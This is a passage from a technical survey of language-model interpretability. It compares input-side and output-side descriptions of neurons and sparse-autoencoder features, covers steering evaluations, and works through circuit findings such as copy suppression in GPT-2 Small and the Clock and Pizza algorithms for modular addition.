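Only 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B received a validated description. In Gemma, these descriptions generally predicted what would activate a feature better than descriptions based on activating texts, but they left out more of the other things that activate it. This is to be expected from a method that tests tokens without context.

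### Interference

The main objection to effective weights is that many large ones may have no function. When features outnumber the stream's dimensions, they have to overlap, so even unrelated features have nonzero dot products. With 4,096 write directions and 4,096 read directions placed at random in 256 dimensions, a typical cosine would be about 0.06, but the largest of the 16.8 million would be about 0.33. The two features with the largest cosine might never be active on the same text.

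Not every strong link is an accident of this kind. Among the 620 million pairs of neurons in GPT-2 Small, Wang found 78,861 with an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.23, whereas random directions would give essentially none. For pairs above 0.5, the two neurons' activations on ordinary text had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. But a correlation doesn't show that the link helps the model.

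In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They left out normalization so that products of the model's matrices would be exact. They then replaced the MLP with a transcoder plus a correction for its errors, and multiplied out every path between tokens, positions, features and logits. This gave about 331 million effective weights.

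In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest effective weight on the direct path from "IN" promotes "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse, which is impossible to tell from the weight alone.

#### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues scored the weights in two ways. *Effectiveness* is how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities, for better or worse. (The name is unfortunate here, since most effective weights turn out to have very little effectiveness.) For a weight w that leads directly to the logit of token j, it is

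½ w² × average of s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ),

where s is the source's activity and pⱼ is the probability the model gives to token j. A large weight therefore scores low if its source is rarely active or its target is never plausible at the time. Suppose two weights share a source that is active, with s = 1, on 1% of tokens. One has size 4 but promotes a token with a probability of one in a million, and the other has size 1 and promotes a token with a probability of 20%. Their scores are about 0.00000008 and 0.0008, so the smaller weight is 10,000 times as effective.

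*Helpfulness* is the average rise in the model's loss from removing the weight. It is positive if the weight improves predictions and negative if it harms them. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so a reliable estimate can take a billion tokens of text. The researchers computed helpfulness for samples of weights and used effectiveness, which takes much less compute, for all weights.

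Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights correctly promoted the bytes that begin Chinese characters, but for a feature that responds to the ends of French words, they promoted Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moved the Arabic tokens down the list, but some harmful weights remained among the helpful ones. The sampled weights were all helpful only at the very top of the list.

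#### What remained after pruning

Removing the least effective weights first had the following cost, on a model whose loss was 3.38 nats per token:

| Effective weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

So most of the effective weights in this model do almost nothing. But 15% of 331 million is still about 50 million, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping only 1%, roughly the original model's parameter count, hurt performance badly.

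Better scoring probably wouldn't solve this. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, although many of these values were too small to distinguish from zero. Turner and colleagues estimated that the most helpful 2.43% of weights would account for 90% of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million weights, and the estimate assumes that the effects of removing individual weights can be summed. They conclude that tokens and transcoder features may be the wrong endpoints for these paths, and that different units might need far fewer links.

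### What the product leaves out

A product of weight matrices describes a fixed linear path, but several transformer operations aren't fixed or linear. Normalization, for example, divides the residual stream by a number that depends on the text. Elhage and colleagues note that this makes paths through different sets of layers hard to compare, because each set involves different divisors. Entropy neurons affect the output by changing the divisor, even though they have almost no effective weight to any logit.

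Attention patterns also depend on the text. The full OV circuit gives the effect of a source token if the head attends to it, so a large entry for "Paris" has no effect in a head that never attends to "Paris". An analyst can record the attention pattern on a real text and hold it fixed, which makes the path through the head linear again, but only for that text. QK is harder to analyze in models with rotary position embeddings, such as Llama, Gemma and Pythia. These models rotate queries and keys according to their positions, so the QK matrix between two tokens changes with the distance between them. Merullo and colleagues list this as a limitation of their Q- and K-composition scores.

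A chain of weight products has to end at a nonlinearity. The product W_in · OV · W_E shows how strongly each token drives a neuron through a head, and W_U W_out shows how the neuron affects the logits. Multiplying the two would assume that the neuron's output is proportional to its input, but a ReLU neuron outputs zero unless its total input is positive. That total is a sum over many paths, so no single path determines whether the neuron is active.

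In the tiny model, Turner and colleagues found a feature whose weights along one path are misleading. The feature responds to line breaks in blocks of code, but its largest positive weights on the direct path come from token positions, which would suggest that it detects where a token is in the text. The position inputs that arrive through attention almost exactly cancel the direct ones. Attention to earlier code activates the feature, and line breaks and other whitespace tokens receive similar amounts of this input. Strongly negative direct weights on the other whitespace tokens keep the feature off everywhere except at line breaks.

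## Neurons and features whose inputs and outputs mean different things

A single label, such as "the Ireland neuron", describes a whole component only if the component writes roughly what it reads. For an MLP neuron, an analyst can make a quick first check from the weights by comparing the read and write vectors directly, since both lie in the residual stream.

### Enrichment and depletion neurons

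Gerstner and Schütze made this comparison in 12 models with gated neurons, from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. For each neuron, they computed the cosine of w_out with w_in and with w_gate. Only the first cosine has a meaningful sign, because flipping w_in and w_out together leaves the neuron's behavior unchanged but reverses the sign of the second. With a cutoff of 0.5, the two cosines define six classes:

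| Cosine of w_in and w_out | w_gate aligned with w_out, in either direction | w_gate not aligned with w_out |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Below −0.5 | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| In between | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

An enrichment neuron adds to the direction it reads, and a depletion neuron subtracts from it. The conditional versions do the same, but a different direction controls the gate. A proportional change neuron writes along its gate direction, and w_in sets the amount and the sign. An orthogonal output neuron writes a direction it doesn't read, like the earlier matrix that reads Paris and Lyon and writes French.

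A cosine of 0.5 is a loose test of whether a neuron writes what it reads, although it is far above chance (two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02). At 0.5, only a quarter of w_out's squared length lies along w_in. Even at 0.8, roughly the highest value Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2, more than a third lies elsewhere. Gerstner and Schütze chose the word "enrichment" partly because a neuron that passes this test often adds something related to what it reads, such as Dublin in response to Ireland.

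In Llama-3.2-3B, the study's representative model, 25% of neurons write along a direction they read, rising to 50% in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons. The remaining 75% of the model's neurons belong to the orthogonal output class, so we can infer little about what they write from an input label.

All 12 models show a similar pattern, with a median cosine between w_in and w_out that is positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last layers. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that early-middle neurons help the model recall facts by adding related concepts to a token's representation, while late neurons remove attributes not needed for the next prediction. They planned ablation experiments to test this. Their six main case studies can't test the explanation for early-middle neurons, because all six neurons come from the last four layers of OLMo-7B.

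The pattern may not hold for older architectures. In GPT-2, whose neurons have no gate, Gurnee and colleagues found depletion neurons mostly in earlier layers.

#### Two neurons with the same input label

Take a stream with two dimensions, Ireland and Dublin, and two SwiGLU neurons. Both have w_gate = w_in = (1, 0), so an analyst who inspects the input side would label both "Ireland". One writes (0.8, 0.6), which makes it an enrichment neuron, and the other writes (−0.8, 0.6), which makes it a depletion neuron. Leaving normalization aside, they change the stream as follows:

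| Stream before | After the enrichment neuron | After the depletion neuron |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1.58, 0.44) | (0.42, 0.44) |
| (−1, 0) | (−0.78, 0.16) | (−1.22, 0.16) |

The two neurons have identical activations on every input, so no collection of activating texts could distinguish them. But when Ireland is present, one neuron strengthens it and the other, the depletion neuron, removes more than half of it. The output side distinguishes them, but an analyst who read only the top of each token list would label the depletion neuron "Dublin" and miss that it suppresses Ireland.

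The second row shows that the class names are accurate only when the gate is positive. When the gate is slightly negative, Swish is negative too, so the enrichment neuron weakens "minus Ireland" and the depletion neuron strengthens it. Gerstner and Schütze found a real example in OLMo-7B's last layer, where a depletion neuron for the word "again" reinforces that word when the stream contains only a little of it, such as after "once".

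#### When different directions share a meaning

A low cosine doesn't prove that two directions have different meanings. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). If (1, 1) is the direction for "well", a neuron with these two read vectors checks for "well" twice. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking and found it in several neurons. It makes a neuron more selective, because both readings must be positive for the neuron to respond strongly in the intended way. One read vector gives a positive reading on half of the plane, but two at right angles both give positive readings on only a quarter of it.

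The cosine is therefore useful for sorting neurons, but an analyst still has to read the token lists for both sides before giving both sides a single label.

### Encoders and decoders

Instead of neurons, analysts often label the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) or transcoders. Both tools turn a vector x into a long list of activations, most of them zero, and build an output from that list:

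a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

output = W_dec a + b_dec

Here σ is a nonlinear function that removes weak or negative activations. Each feature's read direction is its encoder vector, a row of W_enc, and its write direction is its decoder vector, a column of W_dec. An SAE's output approximates its input x, while a transcoder's output approximates what an MLP layer writes, so a transcoder feature, like a neuron, can read one concept and write another.

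In an SAE, a feature's encoder and decoder vectors concern the same signal in x but play different roles. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) apply Haufe and colleagues' distinction between filters and patterns. They treat the decoder as the better representation of the feature because the encoder is a filter.

Neither the encoder vector nor the decoder vector of an SAE feature shows how the feature affects the model's output, because the SAE only reconstructs the residual stream and later layers determine that effect. An analyst can test it by steering the model, which means adding a multiple of the decoder vector to the stream and observing how the output changes. For SAE features, the "output side" usually means this effect.

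### Describing a feature by what it promotes

Most automatic labeling uses only the input side. A language model receives the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a description of what they share. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared this method, which they call MaxAct, with two that use the output side:

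- VocabProj projects the feature's vector onto the vocabulary and describes the top and bottom tokens.
- TokenChange amplifies the feature on 32 random pieces of text and describes the tokens whose logits change most.

They tested the descriptions on about 12,000 SAE features and MLP neurons from Gemma-2 2B, two versions of Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-2 Small, scoring inputs and outputs separately. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, a judge saw text that the model had generated while the researchers amplified the feature, along with text generated while they amplified each of two other features. The description passed if the judge matched it to the right text, which would happen a third of the time by chance.

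MaxAct did better on the input test and the output-based methods did better on the output test, often by wide margins of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining all three methods gave the best results overall. In Gemma-2, the combinations beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points on both tests. Among the combinations, giving the raw evidence to one language model generally worked better on the input test, while joining the finished descriptions worked better on the output test.

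One feature shows why analyzing both sides is necessary. It activates on text about business competition and promotes words about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input descriptions (MaxAct) and output descriptions (VocabProj) of 100 Gemma features that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23%, the output description was a broader version of the input one. For the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear relation.

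Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, found even less agreement. They built an AI agent that repeatedly tests and revises a description of each side, then examined 215 Gemma-2-2B features with reliable descriptions of both. Only 29.3% had the same meaning on both sides. In 63.7%, the meanings differed but were clearly connected. For example, one feature responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. They found no connection in the other 7%, including a feature that responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". These shares are approximate, because two human raters who sorted 40 features into the same three groups agreed on only 70% of them.

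Output descriptions also have limits. Both output methods describe features in terms of tokens, so they may fail on a feature that tracks position in the text, and they would reveal little about an entropy neuron. Liu and colleagues report that in early layers, VocabProj often just returns the tokens that activate the feature.

#### Features that only seemed dead

An SAE feature is "dead" if it never activates on the dataset an analyst uses, which leaves MaxAct with nothing to describe. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 such features from Gemma-2 2B and used their output descriptions and top tokens to write prompts that might activate them. This revived 85 features from MLP layers, or 9.1%, and 491 from the residual stream. (The paper gives the latter as 62%, but if half of the sample came from the residual stream, it would be 53%.)

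A prompt with just the start-of-text marker and one token was enough to activate 73% of the revived features. This shows that a feature's failure to activate on one dataset is weak evidence that it has no function. But a feature that responds to such an unusual prompt may still play no part when the model processes ordinary text.

### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each SAE feature an input score and an output score. Both scores use the 20 tokens that rank highest when the feature's decoder vector is projected onto the vocabulary.

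The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they gave the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", amplified the feature and found the listed token that the model then ranked highest. They computed

(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

for that token, and subtracted the value without amplification. A feature scores close to 1 if amplifying it makes the model almost certain to produce one of its own top tokens.

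Two features of Gemma-2-2B show the difference. A layer-8 feature for "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer-22 feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it moderately produced fluent sentences about a girl's hair.

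In a study of 100 features per layer in Gemma-2 2B and 9B, features in the first half of each model typically had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, this reversed. Features in between tended to score low on both, and few features anywhere scored high on both. Those that did were often poor for steering, because they promoted words that tend to follow their top tokens, such as "lenses" after "contact".

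A low input score means only that a feature's triggers differ from its projected tokens, and the feature may still have a clear trigger. The tourism feature could have an excellent input description and still score zero. Gemma's tied embeddings may also partly explain the pattern across layers. In an early layer, a decoder vector that resembles the current token's embedding automatically has that token near the top of its projection. In an untied model, the same kind of feature might get a low input score.

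### Choosing features for steering

Arad and colleagues used output scores to choose features for steering. Without a filter, the generated texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from a feature's top 20. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised this average to between 1.1 and 1.4. Some of that increase follows from how the output score is defined, because it is based on the same 20 tokens.

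The steering benchmark AxBench is a more independent test. A language model judges whether the steered text includes the intended concept, follows the user's instruction and reads fluently, and the overall score runs from 0 to 2. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on 90 SAEs they had trained.

| Study | Model and layer | No filter | Output-score filter |
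|---|---|---|---|
| Arad and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.293 | 0.546 |
| Arad and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 0.387 | 0.470 |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 0.133 | 0.233 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-3B, layer 17 | 0.171 | 0.292 |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.142 | 0.255 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain for their filtered features over AxBench's published SAE scores of 0.191 and 0.140. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the gain was 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31. The higher average also covers fewer concepts, because the filter discards any concept whose feature scores too low. Prompting the model to mention the concept scored about 1.07.

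Wang and colleagues also checked whether SAEs with more interpretable features, judged by how well a description predicts activation, were better for steering. The rank correlation between interpretability and steering was only 0.30. Steering worked best with the features that most changed how sharply the model concentrates its probability on the top tokens, whatever those tokens were. Steering with these features scored 0.328, 0.399 and 0.289 on the three models. But they tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which probably inflates these figures.

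In 2026, Liu and colleagues tested the output-score filter on Gemma-2-2B, using 500 concepts in layer 20. Across all the cutoffs they tried, the filter did about 6% worse than no filter, while one based on their descriptions of both inputs and outputs did 23% better. High output scores often coincided with text that was repetitive or ignored the instruction. Wang and colleagues found a gain from the output-score filter on the same model, but they used a different layer and different SAEs, so the filter's value seems to depend on the setup.

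Jørgensen and Hansen give evidence that input labels can be useful for steering. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic, and looked for SAE features active on a large share of the tokens in posts with a given tag. They then steered Gemma-2-9B with the best matches. For several sites, this worked about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, though not as well as prompting. Removing the method's output-score filter lowered performance only modestly.

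These labels are stricter than ordinary MaxAct labels. To get one, a feature has to be active through much of a post on the topic and mostly inactive elsewhere, while a MaxAct description may be based on a handful of passages. Features that track a whole topic may also be ones whose inputs and outputs mean the same thing. So a carefully tested input label can help find features for steering, but steering is still needed to confirm the label.

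### Matching the side to the task

For monitoring, the input side matters most. An alarm that goes off when a feature activates depends on the encoder, and it works whether or not the feature affects the output. The two Ireland neurons above would be equally good detectors. The label still needs testing on near misses as well as clear cases. Liu and colleagues required the feature to activate on at least 80% of texts that fit a description and to stay inactive on at least 80% of closely related texts that didn't.

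The safest label format is "responds to X, promotes Y", with a single label only where X and Y match. If an analyst can describe only one side, input descriptions are the better choice in early layers and output descriptions in late ones. In the middle layers, Liu and colleagues found that neither activating texts nor vocabulary projection reliably indicated a feature's effect, so the analyst has to amplify the feature and measure the effect.

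Evidence about steering has to come from the output side. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that activations and outputs recorded on ordinary text can't in general determine what an intervention will do. Suppose every recorded activation has the form (x₁, 0), and the model's output on each is x₁. Both x₁ + 5x₂ and x₁ − 5x₂ fit these records, so either could be the full rule. Adding (0.8, 0.6) to the activation would raise the output by 3.8 under the first rule and lower it by 2.2 under the second.

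An analyst who has the model can resolve this with the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. Computing it takes one backward pass per prompt, and it predicts the effect of any small edit. Guo and colleagues removed single features in four pairs of models and SAEs and checked the cases where the output changed. The gradient predicted the direction of the change 91–97% of the time, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe fitted to the activations. The probe seems to have done worse partly because it used only the last token, and so predicted no change for features active elsewhere.

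Larger edits are harder to predict because a feature's effect can change in kind as steering gets stronger. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that activates most strongly on texts containing the kind of disclaimers an AI model might give about itself. Without steering, 87.5% of answers to questions about the model's identity contained a disclaimer. At a moderate strength, the model instead answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. At twice that strength, the disclaimers disappeared. Steering a feature in Gemma-2-2B produced a cleaner switch, from disclaimers to speaking as a collective "we".

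It isn't clear how common such switches are. A search through 50 Qwen features found no other coherent one, because the text had usually broken down by the strength at which a switch might appear. Standard repetition checks can miss this breakdown, and they did not flag some outputs whose vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore recommend testing several strengths, measuring vocabulary variety, and comparing the feature with random directions that disturb the stream by the same amount.

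## How the choice of side changed two published circuit findings

A circuit is a group of components that together carry out one task. Researchers described two attention heads in GPT-2 Small mainly by what the heads write, then another team worked out what triggers them, which changed the description. Several teams inferred different algorithms in small networks trained on arithmetic, but the choice of side explains little of that disagreement.

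### A circuit that completes a name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a task that several later studies reuse. The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the model has to avoid the name that occurs twice. Across 100,000 such sentences, the correct name had a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56.

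To find the heads that directly affect this lead, the team introduced path patching. They ran the model on a sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names. They took one head's output from the copy and let it reach the logits of the original run, while holding every other head's output fixed. If the correct name's lead shrinks, the head normally supports the answer. This measures the effect of a head's output, regardless of what caused that output.

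Three heads clearly supported the answer: 9.6 (head 6 of layer 9), 9.9 and 10.0. Wang and colleagues called them name movers. Two others, 10.7 and 11.10, worked against the answer, since replacing their outputs increased the answer's lead, and the team called these negative name movers.

Working backward from the name movers, they assembled a circuit of 26 heads with three main steps:

1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before.
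2. Inhibition heads pass this information to the name movers' queries, which steers their attention away from "John".
3. The name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages, the circuit kept 87% of the lead.

The inhibition heads signal both which name to avoid and where it first occurred. Reversing only the name signal reduced the lead from 3.55 to 1.77, but reversing only the position signal turned it into a deficit of 0.99. Position matters more, which fits the position signal that Merullo and colleagues later found in these heads' weights.

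### Copy scores

Path patching shows that a name mover raises the correct name's logit on these sentences, but not that it would copy other names. Wang and colleagues tested this with a copy score:

1. Take the residual stream at a name's position, just after the first MLP layer.
2. Multiply it by the head's OV matrix, as if the head gave that position all its attention.
3. Apply the final normalization and the unembedding to get logits.
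4. Check whether the original name is among the five highest.

The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples that pass. All three name movers scored above 95%, while the average head scored below 20%. For the negative heads, the researchers reversed the sign of OV before step 3, so a high score means the head strongly suppresses the name it attends to. These heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

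The copy score uses both sides of OV, so Wang and colleagues already had good evidence of what a negative head does once it attends to a name. But step 2 assumes that the head attends to the name, so the score contains no information about the QK matrix and can't show what makes a head attend to a name that it will then suppress. Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads help the model hedge, which would limit its loss when it is wrong.

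Removing all three name movers reduced the correct name's lead by only 5%. Backup heads took over some of the copying, but the negative heads also changed. They lowered the correct name's lead less than before, and head 10.7 even began to raise it slightly. This change needed explaining, because if the negative heads simply suppressed names, removing the name movers should not have affected them.

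### What triggers a negative head

McDougall and colleagues explained this by studying head 10.7 on ordinary web text. They found that the head lowers a token's logit when earlier layers predict that token and it has already appeared in the text, which they call copy suppression. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

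To test the output half of this account, the paper extended the idea behind the copy score from names to the whole vocabulary. It computed the full OV circuit with each token's effective embedding as input. For 84.70% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten that the head suppressed most. Function words such as "of" and "their" were common among the exceptions. On real text, when the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time.

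In 42% of the cases on real text, the attended token was among the ten tokens the head suppressed most, but not first. In 90% of these, the most suppressed token was a related form, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". A strict test of whether each token suppresses itself most would have missed these cases.

The QK matrix shows what triggers the head only if the analyst uses different dictionaries for its two inputs. The query should contain a prediction, so McDougall and colleagues represented it with unembedding vectors. The key should contain the token at an earlier position, so they represented it with effective embeddings. For 95.72% of tokens, the query predicting that token had a higher attention score with the token's own key than with any other key in the vocabulary.

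A simpler explanation for this result could be that the head just attends to earlier copies of the current token. GPT-2 ties its embeddings, so the vector that represents a prediction of "love" is also the raw embedding of "love". To test the simpler explanation, the researchers used effective embeddings for both the query and the key. The tokens then matched themselves much less well, which is evidence against it.

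A toy example shows why this control works. Take a stream with four dimensions, which stand for "love is predicted", "war is predicted", "love is here" and "war is here". A copy-suppression head compares predictions in the query with tokens present in the key. A duplicate-token head compares tokens present in both. The table gives each head's attention score when the query and key both concern "love":

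| Query | Key | Copy-suppression head | Duplicate-token head |
|---|---|---|---|
| "love" predicted | "love" here | 1 | 0 |
| "love" here | "love" here | 0 | 1 |
| "love" predicted | "love" predicted | 0 | 0 |

In a tied model, using raw embeddings for both inputs corresponds to the last row and would reveal neither mechanism. McDougall and colleagues found the expected contrast in GPT-2 Small, where a known duplicate-token head in layer 3 matched tokens much better when the query was an effective embedding.

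They also tested the trigger on the name task by replacing what the negative heads receive from the name movers with activity from sentences about unrelated names. The heads then no longer attended clearly more to the correct name than to the other name. The difference in attention was only 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

This explains why removing the name movers had such a small effect. The name movers predict "Mary", which leads the negative heads to suppress "Mary". Without that prediction, the negative heads suppress "Mary" less. McDougall and colleagues estimated that the two negative heads account for 39% of the model's compensation for losing the name movers. Most of the rest comes from other heads, including backup heads, which attend to a name more when the name movers stop predicting it.

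The explanation is consistent with the hedging idea but doesn't prove it. Removing head 10.7's direct effect changed the model from overconfident to underconfident overall. But McDougall and colleagues caution that better calibration may be a side effect rather than the reason the head develops in training.

### How much of the head copy suppression explains

A head can have a clear mechanism and still do other things. To measure how much of head 10.7's behavior copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else from its direct output:

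1. For each earlier token, they kept only the part of the head's output that lies along that token's unembedding vector and lowers its logit.
2. They kept these outputs only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted at the current position, according to the logit lens. They replaced the others with averages.
3. They measured D, the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the original ones.
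4. They compared D with D₀, the divergence when they replaced all of the head's direct output with its average.

The share explained is 1 − D/D₀, where D₀ is the divergence under the full replacement and D is the divergence with the restricted head. If D₀ is 0.10 and D is 0.02, the mechanism explains 80%.

| Restriction applied | Share of the head's effect explained |
|---|---|
| Output restricted to suppression of the attended token (step 1) | 81.1% |
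| Source tokens restricted to those the model predicts (step 2) | 95.2% |
| Both | 76.9% |

The combined score is high for a single head on general text, but the test is lenient. Many other heads in the last three layers also kept more than half of their effect under these restrictions, though none kept as much as head 10.7. Copy suppression explained 82% of that head's average effect on the loss, but only 45% when the researchers used the absolute size of each change, which prevents helpful and harmful effects from canceling.

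The explanation is weaker on the input side. Step 2 filters tokens by how strongly the model predicts them, but it leaves the attention weights as the model computed them. In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention score for each earlier token using only the part of the query along that token's unembedding vector. This recovered 25% of the head's effect. Adding the directions of related words and fitting a scale and an offset for every token raised this to 61%.

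Much of the trigger therefore lies outside the unembedding vectors. This agrees with the name task, where the perpendicular parts of the query mattered slightly more than the parallel ones. The researchers could not say what the perpendicular parts represent, but those parts come largely from the same name movers that predict the name, so they may be another form of the same signal.

### The circuit in weight components

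The original circuit specifies which heads influence one another but leaves out much of the weight-level detail. For example, Wang and colleagues noted that they had not checked whether the duplicate-token heads' QK matrices detect matching tokens. Cao and colleagues later analyzed the circuit on the sentence about Mary and John using ASPD, their method of pairing rank-one weight components with activation features.

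Their results mostly agree with the known roles of the heads:

| Head | What its components respond to | What the head writes or does |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, duplicate-token | "John" in both query and key | Signals a repeated name or token |
| 5.5, induction | Names in the query, tokens after names in the key | Signals a repeated sequence |
| 8.6, inhibition | Names and pronouns, more strongly when repeated | Promotes or suppresses certain names and pronouns |
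| 9.6, name mover | Female words at "Mary" | Promotes female names and suppresses male ones |

The output components of heads 3.0 and 5.5 were among the strongest inputs to head 8.6, so the decomposition shows which directions carry the signals between these heads. When Cao and colleagues deleted one pair of query and key components from head 8.6, its attention to the second "John" weakened greatly, and a similar edit removed the induction pattern in head 5.5. These edits support the labels given to the components that control attention. The evidence for how the components affect the final answer is less direct because it relies on gradient estimates.

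Some of the labels are too broad. Cao and colleagues found no component specific to "Mary" in head 9.6. Promoting female names is enough to choose Mary over John, but not over Anna. The head's high copy score shows that it can distinguish individual names, so the decomposition must be missing some of that detail. The analysis used only one sentence, which made the gap easy to overlook.

There is a similar problem with head 11.10's trigger. The head's most important query components are active on prepositions and verbs, such as the "to" at the end of the sentence. These components describe the text at the query position, but not the prediction that the residual stream contains there. McDougall and colleagues found that prediction by comparing the query with unembedding vectors.

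### Clocks and pizzas

The disagreements in the arithmetic networks have other causes. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition, which adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. When p is 12, as on a clock, 8 + 6 = 2. These networks memorize their training examples first and generalize only much later, which researchers call grokking.

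Nanda and colleagues inferred that the trained network turns numbers into angles. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the calculation by layer. For each of several frequencies w, which are multiples of 2π/p:

1. The embedding represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), which locate it on a circle, and does the same for b.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine them to get cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and the corresponding sine.
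3. The output weights give each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)).

The score is highest when c is the correct remainder, because the angle is then zero. On a 12-hour clock with w = 30°, 8 and 6 become 240° and 180°. Their sum is 420°, which is the same as 60°, the angle for 2. So 2 gets a score of 1, while 3 gets 0.87. The network adds the scores from several frequencies, which widens the gap.

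On the input side, the circles appear in the embedding. On the output side, the map from neurons to logits reads off cos(w(a + b − c)), according to the summary in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024). Nanda and colleagues also analyzed the activations between the embedding and this map, and removed individual frequencies to confirm the algorithm.

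Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this the Clock algorithm and found that similar networks often use another, which they called the Pizza algorithm. It adds the two points on the circle as vectors instead of multiplying sines and cosines. The sum points halfway between them. For 8 and 6, the sum points to 210°, and doubling that angle gives 420° again, the angle for 2.

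The weakness of this approach is that points on opposite sides of the circle cancel. For one frequency, an idealized Pizza network multiplies the Clock's score by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. The table shows the score for the correct answer, 2, on a 12-hour clock:

| Numbers | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 4 + 10 | 1 | 0 |

A network that uses the Pizza algorithm therefore needs other frequencies to handle pairs such as 4 and 10.

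The two algorithms differ in how they combine the inputs. Both can start from the same circular embeddings, so the embeddings alone are not enough to distinguish them. For a given pair of numbers a and b, both also produce logits that vary with c in the same way, so the analyst has to compare pairs with different gaps between a and b to see the difference in the logits.

Zhong and colleagues reached a different conclusion from Nanda and colleagues because the two papers mostly describe different networks, not different sides of the same one. Zhong and colleagues found that the algorithm itself changes sharply with the width of the network and the strength of its attention. Some networks also run several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel.

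The difference between Clock and Pizza networks also depends on the level of description. Their low-level details differ, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) fits both into a single scheme, in which each group of neurons narrows the answer to roughly evenly spaced numbers. In a Pizza network with p = 59, for example, neurons with frequency 15 respond about every 59/15 ≈ 3.9 steps, so a neuron active at a is also active near a + 4 and a − 4. Several groups with different spacings together can identify the answer, much as several remainders can identify a number.

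### Matrices or cosets

The dispute over group arithmetic is a better test of whether the choice of side matters, because the teams studied the same task with the same kind of network. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third, where every element has an inverse. The main example is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five items. Combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and the order can change the result.

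The network receives two rearrangements, x and y, and has to name their product xy. Researchers still use this task in 2026. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) trains on a random 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs, which leaves 8,640 for testing. The network has one hidden layer, and its score for a possible answer z is

bias(z) + sum over neurons of u(z) ReLU(l(x) + r(y)).

Each neuron therefore has two functions on its input side, l for the left element and r for the right, and one function, u, on its output side.

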